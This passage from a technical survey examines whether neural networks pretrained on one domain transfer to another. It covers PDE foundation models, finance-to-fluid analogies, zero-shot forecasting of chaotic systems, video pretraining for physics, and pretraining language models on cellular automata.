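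The labels from potential flow were no more accurate than those from the artificial rule. On one car that Li and Xiao examined, the relative error in surface pressure was 1.61 for potential flow and 1.56 for the artificial rule. Predicting zero everywhere would have given a smaller error than either. But potential flow puts high pressure at the front and suction on the roof, as the detailed simulation does. This pattern, which depends on the whole shape of the car, seems to be what transferred.

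Some of the benefit may still come from the shapes of the objects. GeoPT pretrains on invented motions around objects instead of fluid flow. Pretraining on potential flow was better than GeoPT in 21 of the 24 combinations, but GeoPT was better in the other three, all for aircraft and with 80 or 100 simulations.

Li and Xiao then fine-tuned the network pretrained on potential flow to predict the greatest stress in a car's structure during a crash. With 20 training cases, pretraining reduced the error by 13.2%. With 40 and 60 cases, it increased the error by 21.7% and 7.7%, and with 80 it made almost no difference. On average, it increased the error by 3.9%. They ran each experiment only once, so the differences in whether pretraining helped or hurt may be due to chance, but the results show no reliable benefit.

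### From fluids to shocks and cracks

*Out-of-Distribution Transfer of PDE Foundation Models to Material Dynamics Under Extreme Loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) studied two more distant targets. In one, an explosion drives a shock wave through layers of materials such as copper and steel. In the other, cracks spread through tungsten. The networks had to predict the final state directly from the initial one.

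They compared pretrained and from-scratch versions of Poseidon and MORPH, two architectures that Chu and colleagues also tested. Poseidon was pretrained only on fluid simulations. MORPH was pretrained on more varied data in one, two and three dimensions, including chemical reactions and magnetised fluids.

Pretraining helped Poseidon on both shocks and cracks. It roughly halved the error at most, and the benefit shrank as the target training data increased from 100 to 1,600 simulations for shocks and from 4,000 to 64,000 for cracks. Pretraining helped MORPH less on shocks, and the pretrained and from-scratch versions converged as the data increased. On cracks, the pretrained MORPH did worse than the one trained from scratch. A lack of target data can't explain this failure, since even the smallest training set for cracks contained 4,000 simulations.

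For shocks, the choice of architecture mattered more than pretraining. MORPH trained from scratch beat the pretrained Poseidon at every amount of data tested. Resolution may be part of the reason, because Rautela and colleagues had to shrink the images from 1,120 by 400 points to 128 by 128 for Poseidon and then enlarge its predictions, while MORPH worked at full resolution.

### Why the results differ

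The table compares each pretrained network with the same architecture trained from scratch.

| Study | Pretraining data | Target | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farazpay and Bora | Four equations | A fifth equation, 1–16 simulations | Harmful, except with very little data |
| Chu and colleagues | Differs between architectures | Eight systems, hundreds of simulations | Mixed, close to zero on average |
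| Si and Yan | Five reaction-diffusion systems | Three others, 1–10 simulations | Helpful in all nine cases |
| Li and Xiao | Simplified flow | Detailed flow, 10–100 simulations | Helpful in all 24 cases |
| Rautela and colleagues | Mostly fluids | Shocks and cracks, 100–64,000 simulations | Helpful for Poseidon, mixed for MORPH |

The amount of target data is the best-tested factor, because several studies varied it and kept everything else fixed. More target data reduced Poseidon's advantage on shocks and cracks, and for KdV it turned a benefit into harm. But the amount of data can't explain the biggest disagreement, because Farazpay and Bora used about as few simulations as Si and Yan and got the opposite result.

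Similarity between the source and target physics explains more, and two of the studies partly tested it. The network pretrained on potential flow did better on detailed flow but not on crashes. In Chu and colleagues' benchmark, pretraining helped Poseidon on a turbulent fluid, which resembles its pretraining data, and hurt it on a reaction-diffusion equation, which doesn't. But pretraining also helped Poseidon on cracks in a solid, which are unlike its pretraining data, so similarity alone doesn't predict whether pretraining will help.

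It also matters whether one measures distance by comparing equations or predictions. Heat and Burgers share a term, but they require different predictions for the same starting curve. Potential flow and detailed flow give broadly similar pressures at the front and on the roof of the same car. Conflicting answers also make λ large in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, though that bound doesn't cover fine-tuning. But conflict can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining on a random smooth map, which also conflicts with Burgers, did no harm.

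Si and Yan's network had two other advantages that could explain its success. It received four frames as input, which help to identify the equation, and its architecture had separate parts for exchange between neighbours and for local change. Nobody has removed these advantages one at a time. Nor has anyone tested a single pretrained network on target equations that differ by one term at a time, which would show directly whether shared terms predict transfer.

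How the diversity of the sources affects transfer is mostly conjecture. Farazpay and Bora caution that their negative result may not hold for networks pretrained on many more equations. But Si and Yan found transfer with only five equations, and MORPH transferred less well than Poseidon despite having more varied pretraining data. None of these studies varied the number of source equations while keeping the amount of data constant.

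Larger networks often predict better, but it is unclear whether they transfer better. The largest pretrained network was the best in 23 of Chu and colleagues' 40 pairings, but a quarter of the medium and large networks did worse than the small one. Chu and colleagues compared pretraining with training from scratch only at the medium size, so their results don't show whether the gain from pretraining grows with size.

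The choice of comparison can also make pretraining appear to help. Medvedev and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Poseidon with a from-scratch network that had the same number of weights but a different architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues, 2025) reports "robust cross-physics generalization" for a network pretrained and tested on the same twelve datasets from The Well. These results show that one network can learn many systems at once, but not that doing so makes a new system easier to learn.

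Better training from scratch can help as much as pretraining. When Farazpay and Bora trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one, errors on Burgers' equation fell by 30% to 41% without pretraining. They used this method for all the networks in their transfer experiments, so they compared the pretrained networks with a stronger baseline.

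## Does anything learned from financial data carry over to fluids?

Finance and fluids share at least one equation. The advection-diffusion equation, one of the five in Farazpay and Bora's experiments, describes how dye drifts and spreads in water. In the standard model of share prices, it also describes how likely each future price is. If transfer depends on shared equations, this is the most promising link between finance and fluids.

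### A share price as a speck of dye

The model describes *x*, the natural logarithm of the price, so equal steps in *x* are equal percentage changes in the price. Over a short time Δt, *x* changes by μΔt plus a random amount whose typical size is σ√Δt. These random amounts are independent of one another. The drift μ sets the average direction, and the volatility σ sets the size of the random changes.

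Nobody can predict the exact path of *x* in this model, but its probability density *p* follows a fixed rule. Suppose *x* moves up or down by one notch with equal chances. The probability of each notch at the next step is then the average of the current probabilities on either side of it, so 10% and 30% give 20%. Diffusing dye obeys the same averaging rule. With very small steps and a drift, the rule becomes

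∂p/∂t = −μ ∂p/∂x + (σ²/2) ∂²p/∂x²

This is the advection-diffusion equation, and only the names differ:

| Share price | Dye |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the price, *x* | Position along the channel, *x* |
| Probability density, *p* | Concentration, *c* |
| Drift, μ | Speed of the current, *v* |
| Half the squared volatility, σ²/2 | Diffusion coefficient, *D* |
| Price level that ends a contract | Wall that absorbs dye |

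Suppose a share costs 100, with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2 per year. After a year, *x* has risen by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The median price is 100 × e^0.05 ≈ 105, and there is a 68% chance that the price is between 86 and 128. To turn this into the matching dye problem, replace each unit of *x* with a metre and each year with an hour. The current then moves at 0.05 metres per hour, and *D* is 0.02 square metres per hour. After an hour, the centre of the dye is 0.05 metres downstream, and the dye has spread with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.02 × 1) = 0.2 metres.

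Now suppose a contract on this share becomes void if the price ever touches 80. Since ln(80/100) = −0.223, the matching wall is 22 cm upstream, and it removes any dye that reaches it. With *b* = 0.223 and *T* = 1 year, the chance of touching the level is

Φ((−b − μT) / σ√T) + e^(−2μb/σ²) × Φ((−b + μT) / σ√T) ≈ 0.086 + 0.572 × 0.193 ≈ 0.20,

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The price ends the year below 80 in 8.6% of cases. In another 11% it touches 80 and recovers, but the contract is void anyway. In the channel, the wall has absorbed a fifth of the dye.

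Finance and fluid dynamics share other mathematics too. In *Hydrodynamics of Markets*, Lipton (2023) reduces problems about small disturbances in flows, particles in random fields, and financial contracts to one family of equations and solves them with the same wave-like functions.

However, price data barely expose a network to the equation. A price history is like the path of a single speck of dye, while the equation describes how the whole cloud spreads. A network that forecasts a range of likely prices might learn that the range widens with the square root of time, as the cloud does. But it never receives a cloud as input, whereas a network for fluids does. Price data also contain no wall, because the wall is part of the contract and the share price can fall through 80 as it can through any other level.

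The equation also leaves out most of what makes fluids hard to predict, because it assumes a known, uniform current. In a real fluid, the velocity varies from place to place, the flow carries its own velocity along (as in the Burgers equation), and vortices form. Even if what a network learned about drift and diffusion transferred perfectly, it would therefore help predict how the dye spreads but not how the water moves.

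### Turbulence in currency markets

In real markets, calm periods alternate with volatile ones. Ghashghaie, Breymann and colleagues (1996), in *Turbulent cascades in foreign exchange markets*, compared this with turbulence. They took 1,472,241 quotes for the US dollar against the German mark from a single year and calculated how much the price changed over delays from five minutes to about two days. Extreme changes were much more common than in a bell curve over short delays, but the distribution got closer to a bell curve as the delay grew. Differences in velocity between two points in a turbulent fluid follow the same pattern, with the distance between the points in place of the delay.

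Physicists explain the fluid pattern by a cascade of energy. A moving car or a storm stirs the air over metres or kilometres, the energy passes to smaller and smaller eddies, and friction turns it into heat at a scale of millimetres. Small eddies come in bursts, which produce the extreme differences. Ghashghaie and colleagues proposed that information cascades in a similar way from long-term traders, who check the market now and then, to short-term traders, who watch it all the time. In their analogy, time delay corresponds to distance, and clusters of high volatility to bursts of turbulence.

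The cascade comparison fits Gentner's account of analogy because it drops the attributes of water and keeps a system of relations. But Ghashghaie and colleagues thought it unlikely that a few partial differential equations could model the market, as they do fluids. Even if they were right about the cascade, a network could not learn the equations of fluid motion from exchange rates.

Two replies disputed the cascade as well. Mantegna and Stanley (1996), in *Turbulence and finance?*, compared the S&P 500 share index with measurements of turbulent air in the atmosphere. In both, the typical change grows as a power of the delay, but the exponent *H* is 0.53 for the index and 0.33 for the air. Making the delay 100 times longer therefore makes the typical change about 11 times larger for the index and less than 5 times larger for the air. Where such a power law holds, the correlation between one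 change and the next is

2^(2H − 1) − 1,

which is 0.04 for the index and −0.21 for the air. A rise in air velocity tends to be followed by a partial reversal, while a rise in the index says almost nothing about the direction of the next change.

Arneodo, Bouchaud and colleagues (1996), in *Comment on "Turbulent cascades in foreign exchange markets"*, found no correlation between successive changes in the dollar-mark rate either. They remark that traders could easily make money from any such correlation. They also show that the distribution can approach a bell curve without a cascade, because sums of many independent changes approach one. They fitted a distribution with many extreme values to the five-minute changes and assumed that successive changes are independent. This predicted the distributions for delays of up to five days with no further fitting.

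The analogy holds up only for the behaviour of volatility. Both replies accept that the size of price changes is correlated over time, but their direction is not. Members of the original team developed this part of the analogy further. *A Stochastic Cascade Model for FX Dynamics* (2000) models exchange rates using a cascade of volatility across time scales. *Markov properties of high frequency exchange rate data* (2001) reports that exchange rates are in some respects closer to an idealised theory of turbulence than real fluids are. Markets and fluids still differ at the smallest scales, where viscosity smooths a fluid but markets have extra random noise.

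A network trained on exchange rates could learn that large changes tend to follow large changes, which is true of turbulent air as well. It would also learn that the direction of the next change is nearly unpredictable, which is false for turbulent air and could cause negative transfer.

### From some stocks to others

Transfer within finance has clearer support. Sirignano and Cont (2018), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, studied order books, which list how many shares people are offering to buy or sell at each price. They trained a network to predict whether the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices would next move up or down. They used data from 464 NASDAQ stocks between January 2014 and May 2015 for training, then tested the network on 25 other stocks over the following three months.

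The network was more accurate on all 25 test stocks than networks trained on each stock's own history, by 1.45 percentage points on average, but this partly reflects its training data, which were hundreds of times larger. A more informative comparison is with a network trained on all 489 stocks, including the 25 test stocks. It was only 0.15 points more accurate on those 25, so the first network must have learned relations that the stocks share. In a related test on about 500 unseen stocks, accuracy was still stable 18 months after the training period.

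Sirignano and Cont describe one of these relations. The more shares are on sale at the best price, compared with the number buyers want, the more likely the next price move is to be downward. This relation corresponds to the market sense of "flow", and it holds for companies that have little else in common. Applying it across stocks is still near transfer, because they all trade on the same exchange and the network receives the same form of input for each.

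An order book looks more like a fluid on a grid than a price series does, because it gives an amount at each of several neighbouring prices. But water that leaves one cell has to enter a neighbouring cell, whereas people can add or cancel orders at one price without changing the amount at the next. Training on order books therefore would not teach a network that the total amount stays the same, which is a basic rule for fluids.

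### Leaving finance out, or using nothing else

Time-series foundation models are forecasters pretrained on data from many domains, such as electricity demand, traffic and sales. They take any sequence of numbers as input, so researchers can test them on a new domain zero-shot, meaning without further training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested such models on data recorded after their training. The models did well in some domains and were unnecessary or useless in others. The pretraining domains explained this difference, while the regularity and randomness of the series did not. The largest advantage was in the domain that made up most of one model's training data, and only models from that model's family had this advantage. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) also found that zero-shot accuracy depends strongly on how statistically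 similar the pretraining and target data are.

A fair test of transfer therefore has to leave a whole domain out of training, not just later dates. *Delayformer* (2025) trained a forecaster on four energy datasets and tested it on weather, where it was competitive with small models trained on weather alone. But energy and weather data both have strong daily and seasonal cycles, so this result doesn't show that transfer works without such similarities.

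In *Unicorn*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) pretrained a forecaster on financial data alone, using 14,386 stocks from mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States. Its architecture should favour transfer because it assigns every series to a small set of shared prototypes and learns how these interact, rather than how particular stocks affect one another. The same weights can therefore be used for any number of series from any domain. They fine-tuned the forecaster on smaller sets of Chinese and American stocks, where it outperformed the others they tested, but this is again transfer within finance. In their main tests on traffic and electricity data, they trained the network from scratch, so those results don't show whether pretraining on stocks would help there.

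Ding, Mittal and Gopal (2025), in *DELPHYNE*, trained one version of their forecaster on a large public collection of time series and another on the same collection plus financial data. Adding the financial data increased the zero-shot error on measurements from an electricity transformer. After fine-tuning, the two versions were about equally accurate, so fine-tuning might also remove any benefit of training on financial data.

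To find out why financial data did harm, Ding and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of artificial series. One kind consisted of sine and cosine waves, and the other came from GARCH, a standard model of financial volatility in which large changes make further large changes more likely. A network trained on an equal mixture did worse on each kind than a network trained on that kind alone. With 32 past values as input, the mixture-trained network scored −0.073 on waves, compared with −0.133 for the network trained only on waves, and 0.118 on GARCH, compared with 0.088 for the network trained only on GARCH (lower is better). The mixture may have contained fewer examples of each kind, which would explain some of the difference.

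But Ding and colleagues found a similar effect without any neural network. They fitted two statistical models to the same wave data. The model that assumed waves had a squared error of 0.106, while the one that allowed for both waves and GARCH had an error of 0.113. When the data don't show which process produced a series, a forecast has to compromise between the possible processes. This resembles pretraining on several PDEs when a single snapshot isn't enough to identify the equation.

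### Forecasting chaos without training on it

General forecasters have had their most striking success on physical systems. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 in each *Lyapunov time*. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos, a forecaster from Amazon, on 135 such systems, including the Lorenz system, a drastically simplified model of convection. Chronos was trained on about 100 billion observations from 42 real and artificial settings, none of them a chaotic system of this kind.

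Zhang and Gilpin gave Chronos 512 values of one variable and had it predict the next 300, or about ten Lyapunov times. They also trained several other networks from scratch on the same 512 values. The three largest versions of Chronos stayed accurate for longer than all but one of these networks, for up to about one Lyapunov time. Even after its predictions went wrong, Chronos often reproduced the overall shape of the system's motion. Zhang and Gilpin argue that this supports the idea that time series have a common "language" of features shared across domains.

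Such features might include abstract variables, but Zhang and Gilpin also identified a simpler mechanism, which they call *context parroting*. It has three steps:

1. Take the last few values of the input.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the input that most resembles them.
3. Copy whatever came after that stretch.

For example, given 1, 4, 9, 5, 2, 1, 4, the method matches the final "1, 4" with the "1, 4" at the start and predicts 9, 5, 2. Chronos was more accurate when the end of its input closely resembled an earlier part, and less accurate when the system gradually changed, which makes earlier data less useful for predicting what comes next.

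Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned these steps into a forecasting method that needs no training. On the 135 chaotic systems, with 512 values as input, the method was more accurate than Chronos and every other foundation model they tested, and it used about a million times less computation than Chronos. It also reproduced the long-term shape of the motion better.

Copying becomes more accurate with more input, because a longer history contains closer matches. Its error after one step shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where *L* is the length of the input and *d* is the dimension of the region through which the system moves. If *d* is 2, four times as much input halves the error. So a forecaster that improves with more input may be finding better passages to copy, without working out how the system behaves.

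Chronos does more than copy, though. With short inputs it beat parroting, perhaps because it can continue a local trend. When Zhang and Gilpin shuffled the order of short blocks within long inputs, Chronos still forecast better than it did from the last block alone, so it also uses how often values and short patterns occur.

The tests in *Context parroting* include a real fluid problem, the trail of vortices behind an obstacle. Zhang and Gilpin reduced the flow to a few time series, each giving the strength of one spatial pattern, so forecasters that take sequences could handle it. The table gives the average error over 50 steps for selected methods:

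| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Moirai | 0.382 |
| TimeMoE | 0.394 |
| Copying | 0.403 |
| Chronos | 0.431 |
| TimesFM | 0.510 |

Moirai and TimeMoE did slightly better than copying, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.2). All the foundation models in the table learned from mixed data, so even a good result could not be attributed to the financial data.

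Copying is abstract in the sense that it works on heartbeats and electronic circuits as well as fluids, but it is a procedure for sequences and has no variables for rotation, pressure or flow. Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a foundation model that cannot beat copying has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. A model that does beat copying has not necessarily learned the physics either, because it could do so by continuing a trend.

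A network may not learn even this procedure well from financial data. Copying helps prediction when similar stretches have similar continuations, but the direction of price changes is almost independent of what came before. A network trained on prices alone would therefore gain little from copying, unlike one trained on electricity demand, which follows a similar pattern every day.

### An illustrative test from finance to fluids

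We know of no direct test of transfer from finance to fluids. *Transfer learning for nonlinear dynamics and its application to fluid turbulence* (2020) transfers knowledge within fluids, from weaker to stronger turbulence, and credits its success to small-scale behaviour that the two share. The following experiment illustrates how one could test transfer from finance.

The experimenter would pretrain copies of one network on equal amounts of the following data:

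- one-minute price changes of several hundred shares, in their real order;
- the same price changes in random order;
- changes in electricity demand;
- velocity changes from one turbulent flow.

A fifth copy would start from random weights. Shuffling keeps the size of every price change but destroys the clusters of volatility, so any difference between the results for real and shuffled prices must come from the order of the changes. The turbulent source shows whether the network can transfer anything in this set-up.

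The experiment would use two targets, both from a flow that none of the networks had been trained on. One would be the velocity at a single point, which has the same form as a price series. The other would be the velocity at every point on a grid, which requires new input and output layers. The experimenter would fine-tune each network on 10, 100 and 1,000 target examples, tune each network's training settings with equal care, and repeat everything from several random starts.

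| Hypothesis | Velocity at one point | Velocity on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful transfers from finance | Real prices do no better than training from scratch | The same |
| Only general practice with sequences transfers | Real prices, shuffled prices and electricity help about equally | Equal gains, if any |
| A variable for volatility transfers | Real prices beat shuffled prices | Little or no difference between real and shuffled prices |
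| A broader concept of flow transfers | Real prices beat shuffled prices and electricity | Real prices beat both here too |

Suppose that with 100 examples of velocity at one point, a network's error is 0.40 when trained from scratch, 0.34 when pretrained on shuffled prices, and 0.33 when pretrained on real prices. (These numbers are invented.) Pretraining on real prices then reduces the error by 17.5%, but shuffled prices already reduce it by 15%, so the order of the price changes accounts for only 2.5 percentage points.

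Volatility is the most plausible thing to transfer, because large changes cluster in both domains. Successful transfer to a grid of fluid velocities would be much more surprising, because the new layers would have to connect the grid to features learned from single sequences.

If training on real prices did help more than training on shuffled ones, the experimenter would still have to show that volatility was the reason. A linear probe could find the direction in the fine-tuned network that encodes the size of recent changes. If volatility is the reason, removing that direction should eliminate most of the advantage over shuffled prices, while removing a random direction should leave it intact.

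## Can training data with no shared subject matter still help?

Shuffled share prices, one of the sources in the finance experiment above, contain no information about fluids and little about markets. Sources that share no subject matter with the target make a useful test, because any gain must come either from structure that both kinds of data have, such as the need to look back and copy, or from weights that are easier to train. Meaningless sources can still differ a lot in their effects. In Farazpay and Bora's experiments, a random smooth map did no harm, but noise ruined accuracy.

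Most pairs of domains have something in common. Ordinary video and fluid simulations both show things moving continuously through space, even though the video contains no simulated fluids. Text shares less with images or proteins, and strings of random brackets share almost nothing with English.

### Video as preparation for physics

*Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models* (McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2023) compared pretraining on physics with pretraining on video. The physics network learned to predict the next frame of incompressible fluids, shallow water and a reaction-diffusion system. The two video networks were versions of VideoMAE, which learns to fill in short clips with about 90% of the picture hidden. One trained on about 240,000 clips from Kinetics-400 and the other on about 170,000 from Something-Something V2. Both collections show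 people handling objects or interacting with each other.

The targets were two compressible fluids, whose density changes with pressure. The physics network's pretraining data included no compressible fluids. In the "near" task, the fluid moves at about a tenth of the speed of sound and is about as viscous as the fluids in pretraining. In the "far" task, it moves at about the speed of sound with almost no viscosity, and turbulence creates small structures that the pretraining data lacked. McCabe and colleagues chose these labels by judgement, and both tasks are near transfer if judged by the form of the data. The table gives the error in predicting one step ahead, as a fraction of the size of the correct answer.

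| Task | Training examples | Kinetics video | Something-Something video | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 200 | 0.078 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| Near | 400 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Near | 600 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Far | 200 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| Far | 400 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| Far | 600 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The physics network's error was about a third lower than the better video network's on the near task and 40% to 56% lower on the far task. For predictions five steps ahead on the far task, the advantage shrank to between 10% and 25%. McCabe and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the physics network's error on the far task was higher with 600 examples than with 400, so small differences are weak evidence.

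A graph by McCabe and colleagues shows that the physics network also beat the same architecture trained from scratch by a wide margin. It is harder to say whether video pretraining helped, because the from-scratch network had the physics network's architecture, not VideoMAE's, and nobody trained VideoMAE from scratch on these fluids. The best evidence that the video mattered is that the two video networks had the same architecture, yet the one pretrained on Something-Something had lower errors on the near task at every amount of data. Something about the clips, or about how long each network trained on them, must have carried over.

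In a smaller experiment, McCabe and colleagues pretrained a network on 100,000 simulations of advection alone and 100,000 of diffusion alone, then fine-tuned it on systems with both. Its error was much lower than that of a network trained from scratch, with anywhere from 16 to 100,000 target examples. Farazpay and Bora found that pretraining on similar simulations did harm, but their network received a single snapshot, while McCabe's received a history from which it could infer the advection speed and the diffusion rate. This difference fits the explanation that pretraining does harm when the input doesn't identify the equation.

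Pretraining on physics did not help with everything. With 1,000 simulations, it cut the error in estimating a fluid's driving force from 0.43 to 0.20. The pretrained network estimated buoyancy no better than the one trained from scratch, and neither learned much.

### The same network with and without video

In *PhysDial*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with training from scratch, using a newer network. They fine-tuned Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion weights, to predict eight kinds of two-dimensional physical system, then trained the same network from random weights. The network trained from scratch had 1.15 times the error of the fine-tuned one, so by the gain formula, video pretraining removed about 13% of the from-scratch error.

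Video pretraining also changed how the network responded when conditions changed. Dai and colleagues took a fluid driven by a fixed pattern of forces and changed the pattern or its strength partway through. A conventional solver continued the same state twice, once under the old condition (*u*ᴬ) and once under the new one (*u*ᴮ). The response measures how far the network's prediction *û* moved from the first future towards the second:

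r = (*û* − *u*ᴬ) · (*u*ᴮ − *u*ᴬ) / ‖*u*ᴮ − *u*ᴬ‖²

Suppose the state has only two numbers, with *u*ᴬ = (0, 0), *u*ᴮ = (4, 0) and *û* = (3, 1). Then r = 12/16 = 0.75. The prediction has moved three quarters of the way from *u*ᴬ to *u*ᴮ, but its second number is off by 1. Because r doesn't measure that difference, it has to be read together with the error.

| Change in the driving force | Response, pretrained | Response, random start | Error, pretrained | Error, random start |
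|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Narrower bands | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| New pattern | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The pretrained network also responded more to the other three changes, all of which went beyond the training range. Pretraining may have taught it a reusable skill, since a video generator learns to make what happens next depend on a prompt, and Dai and colleagues supplied the physical conditions through the inputs that had carried the prompt and similar guidance. But they made the comparison once and say it does not identify how pretraining improves the response. Both versions presumably used Wan2.1's pretrained encoder, which compresses each frame before the main network receives it. If so, the 13% doesn't include whatever the encoder contributed.

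Physics pretraining seems to help more than video pretraining. Dai and colleagues found that the pretrained Walrus had 41% lower error than the same architecture trained from scratch. Some of this gain may come from overlap, since six of the eight systems come from The Well, on which Walrus was pretrained. The Walrus architecture trained from scratch had only 2% higher error than the video-pretrained network, so a suitable architecture can replace most of what video pretraining provided.

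More video knowledge did not help either. The version of Wan2.1 with 14 billion weights had 1.66 to 1.85 times the error of the smaller version for the same amount of computation, although Dai and colleagues trained the larger one with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. "No shared subject matter" is also only roughly true here, because a general video generator's training videos probably include rivers, smoke and waves.

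### A frozen language model and its learning rate

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu and colleagues froze nearly all of a language model's weights and trained little more than new input and output layers. They reported that the model did about as well as fully trained networks on tasks far removed from text, such as classifying images and proteins. If frozen layers that had learned only from text could process images, they must have learned very general operations.

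Rothermel and colleagues replied in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021) that the result depended on the learning rate. A fully trained network can need much smaller steps than a mostly frozen one, because large steps disrupt pretrained weights that stay fixed in the frozen network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen network scores 70% with large steps and 66% with small ones, while the fully trained network scores 60% with large steps and 78% with small ones. An experimenter who tries only large steps would conclude that freezing is better.

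With tuned learning rates, the frozen networks lost their advantage. But when Rothermel and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, pretrained networks still matched or beat networks trained from scratch. These results removed the evidence that pretrained layers work universally without further training, but there is still evidence that pretraining on text can be a useful starting point for other data.

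In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) still favor the stronger reading, citing the 2021 result as a sign that networks learn general computations. They reason that if text teaches such computations through its structure rather than its meaning, then data without any meaning should prepare a network for text.

### Cellular automata before text

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. Lee and colleagues generated their training data as follows:

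1. Fill a 12-by-12 grid at random with ten symbols.
2. Draw random weights for a tiny neural network that takes a cell and its eight neighbours and returns the cell's next symbol. This is the rule, and it stays fixed for the whole sequence.
3. Apply the rule to every cell, over and over.
4. Discard sequences that a standard compression program can shrink to less than half their size, because they are too predictable.
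5. Cut each grid into 2-by-2 blocks, treat each possible block as a "word", and write the grids out one after another.

Each sequence holds about fifty grids and has its own rule, so the network can predict the next block only by working out the rule from earlier grids and applying it. Lee and colleagues first trained the network on 164 million tokens (the units of text or data a language model processes) from these sequences. They then replaced the layers that translate tokens into activations and back, so the network couldn't carry over anything about particular symbols, and trained it on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

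The gains were measured in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If training from scratch gives a perplexity of 20, a 6% improvement lowers it to 18.8. On a collection of web text, the gain was 8.6% for a model with 400 million weights and 5.8% for one with 3 billion. On another collection, the gain rose from 4% to 6% as the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion weights. The largest model also reached the from-scratch model's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens, even counting the automaton data.

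Gains on reasoning tests varied. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.9% on school mathematics with 32 attempts per question, and from 25.9% to 36.5% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts. The improvement on a programming test was not statistically significant.

Two further results suggest that structure matters. Code gained most from automata with simpler rules, while mathematics and web text gained most from more complex ones. If the automata only made the network easier to train in general, the best complexity would not obviously depend on the target. Lee and colleagues also transferred parts of the network separately. The attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, accounted for most of the gain. The feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, helped only when the automata suited the target.

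A network would use its attention layers to find a matching passage or an unclosed bracket earlier in its input, so this result is consistent with the idea that networks learn reusable operations. It is also consistent with pretraining mainly correcting some imbalance in the attention layers' initial weights.

### Brackets and other rules

In 2025, Hu and colleagues tried a simpler source of training data, strings of brackets in which every opening bracket eventually closes, such as "([()][])". As Stern and colleagues describe below, the best variant had 128 types of bracket and let pairs of different types cross, as in "([)]". To predict such a string, a model must track which brackets are still open, even though they aren't strictly nested.

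| Source | What prediction requires | Reported gain on text |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Tracking what is still open | About 2% lower perplexity, 1 billion weights |
| Cellular automata | Inferring a rule and applying it | 4% to 8.6% lower perplexity, 400 million to 3 billion weights |
| Stack operations | Remembering items in order | Up to 3.9 points on questions with dependent steps |
| Short algorithmic tasks | Copying, sorting, retrieving | Same performance with about 45% less text |

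The last two rows are the experiments of Shinnick and colleagues and of *Procedural Pretraining*, described earlier. Lee and colleagues cite older work in which networks trained on fractals and other computer-generated patterns learned representations that transferred well to photographs. Some of those researchers concluded that the patterns have to reproduce the statistics of natural images. If so, part of the benefit would come from surface statistics.

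### A change in the initial weights

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated the automaton experiment and at first confirmed its result, finding that the model trained on automaton data before text had 5.4% lower perplexity than the one trained only on text. They then changed one setting, reducing the typical size of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. Both models improved, but the text-only model improved enough to close the gap.

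Lee and colleagues argued that initialisation did not explain their gains, because the gains persisted across model sizes and random seeds. But a new seed only draws new numbers from the same distribution, so changing seeds can't reveal that the distribution is a poor choice. They had learned from the 2021 dispute to tune the learning rate for every method, but another setting, the initialisation, caused the same problem.

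A plausible explanation is that pretraining on automata had already adapted the rest of the network to badly scaled inputs, while the from-scratch model had to adapt to them as it learned text. The earlier controls for scale in language models don't rule this out, because they used the scale of the pretrained weights and did not search for the best scale.

Stern and colleagues then asked whether any benefit remains once every method has its best initialisation. They trained models with 336 million weights on a fixed amount of text, with or without training on artificial data first. Brackets and automata both helped when the text was 50 or 100 million tokens long, so there is some transfer at about the amount of language from which a person learns to speak. The advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens, much as it faded in the retina experiments.

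In those experiments, the artificial data came on top of the text and cost extra computation. Stern and colleagues also fixed the total computation, so that every step spent on brackets or automata was a step not spent on text. They tried three situations:

- only 100 million tokens of text were available, so the alternative was to read the same text several times;
- text was unlimited, and they chose the best model size for each of three budgets;
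- a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, of which 1% were artificial.

Training with artificial data never led to better predictions of new text than training on text alone. Even training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text worked better. Text alone was also at least as good on tests of grammar and general ability, with some exceptions at the smallest budget.

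Lee and colleagues made the surprising claim that training on automaton data prepares a model for text better than training on more text does. Stern and colleagues suggest a problem with how such comparisons treat the extra text. Earlier experiments trained the model on the extra text in a separate phase, then restarted the learning-rate schedule and erased the optimiser's memory of recent steps. When Stern and colleagues did the same, the final result got worse. This break is needed when switching from automaton data to text, because the vocabulary changes, but not when all the data are text.

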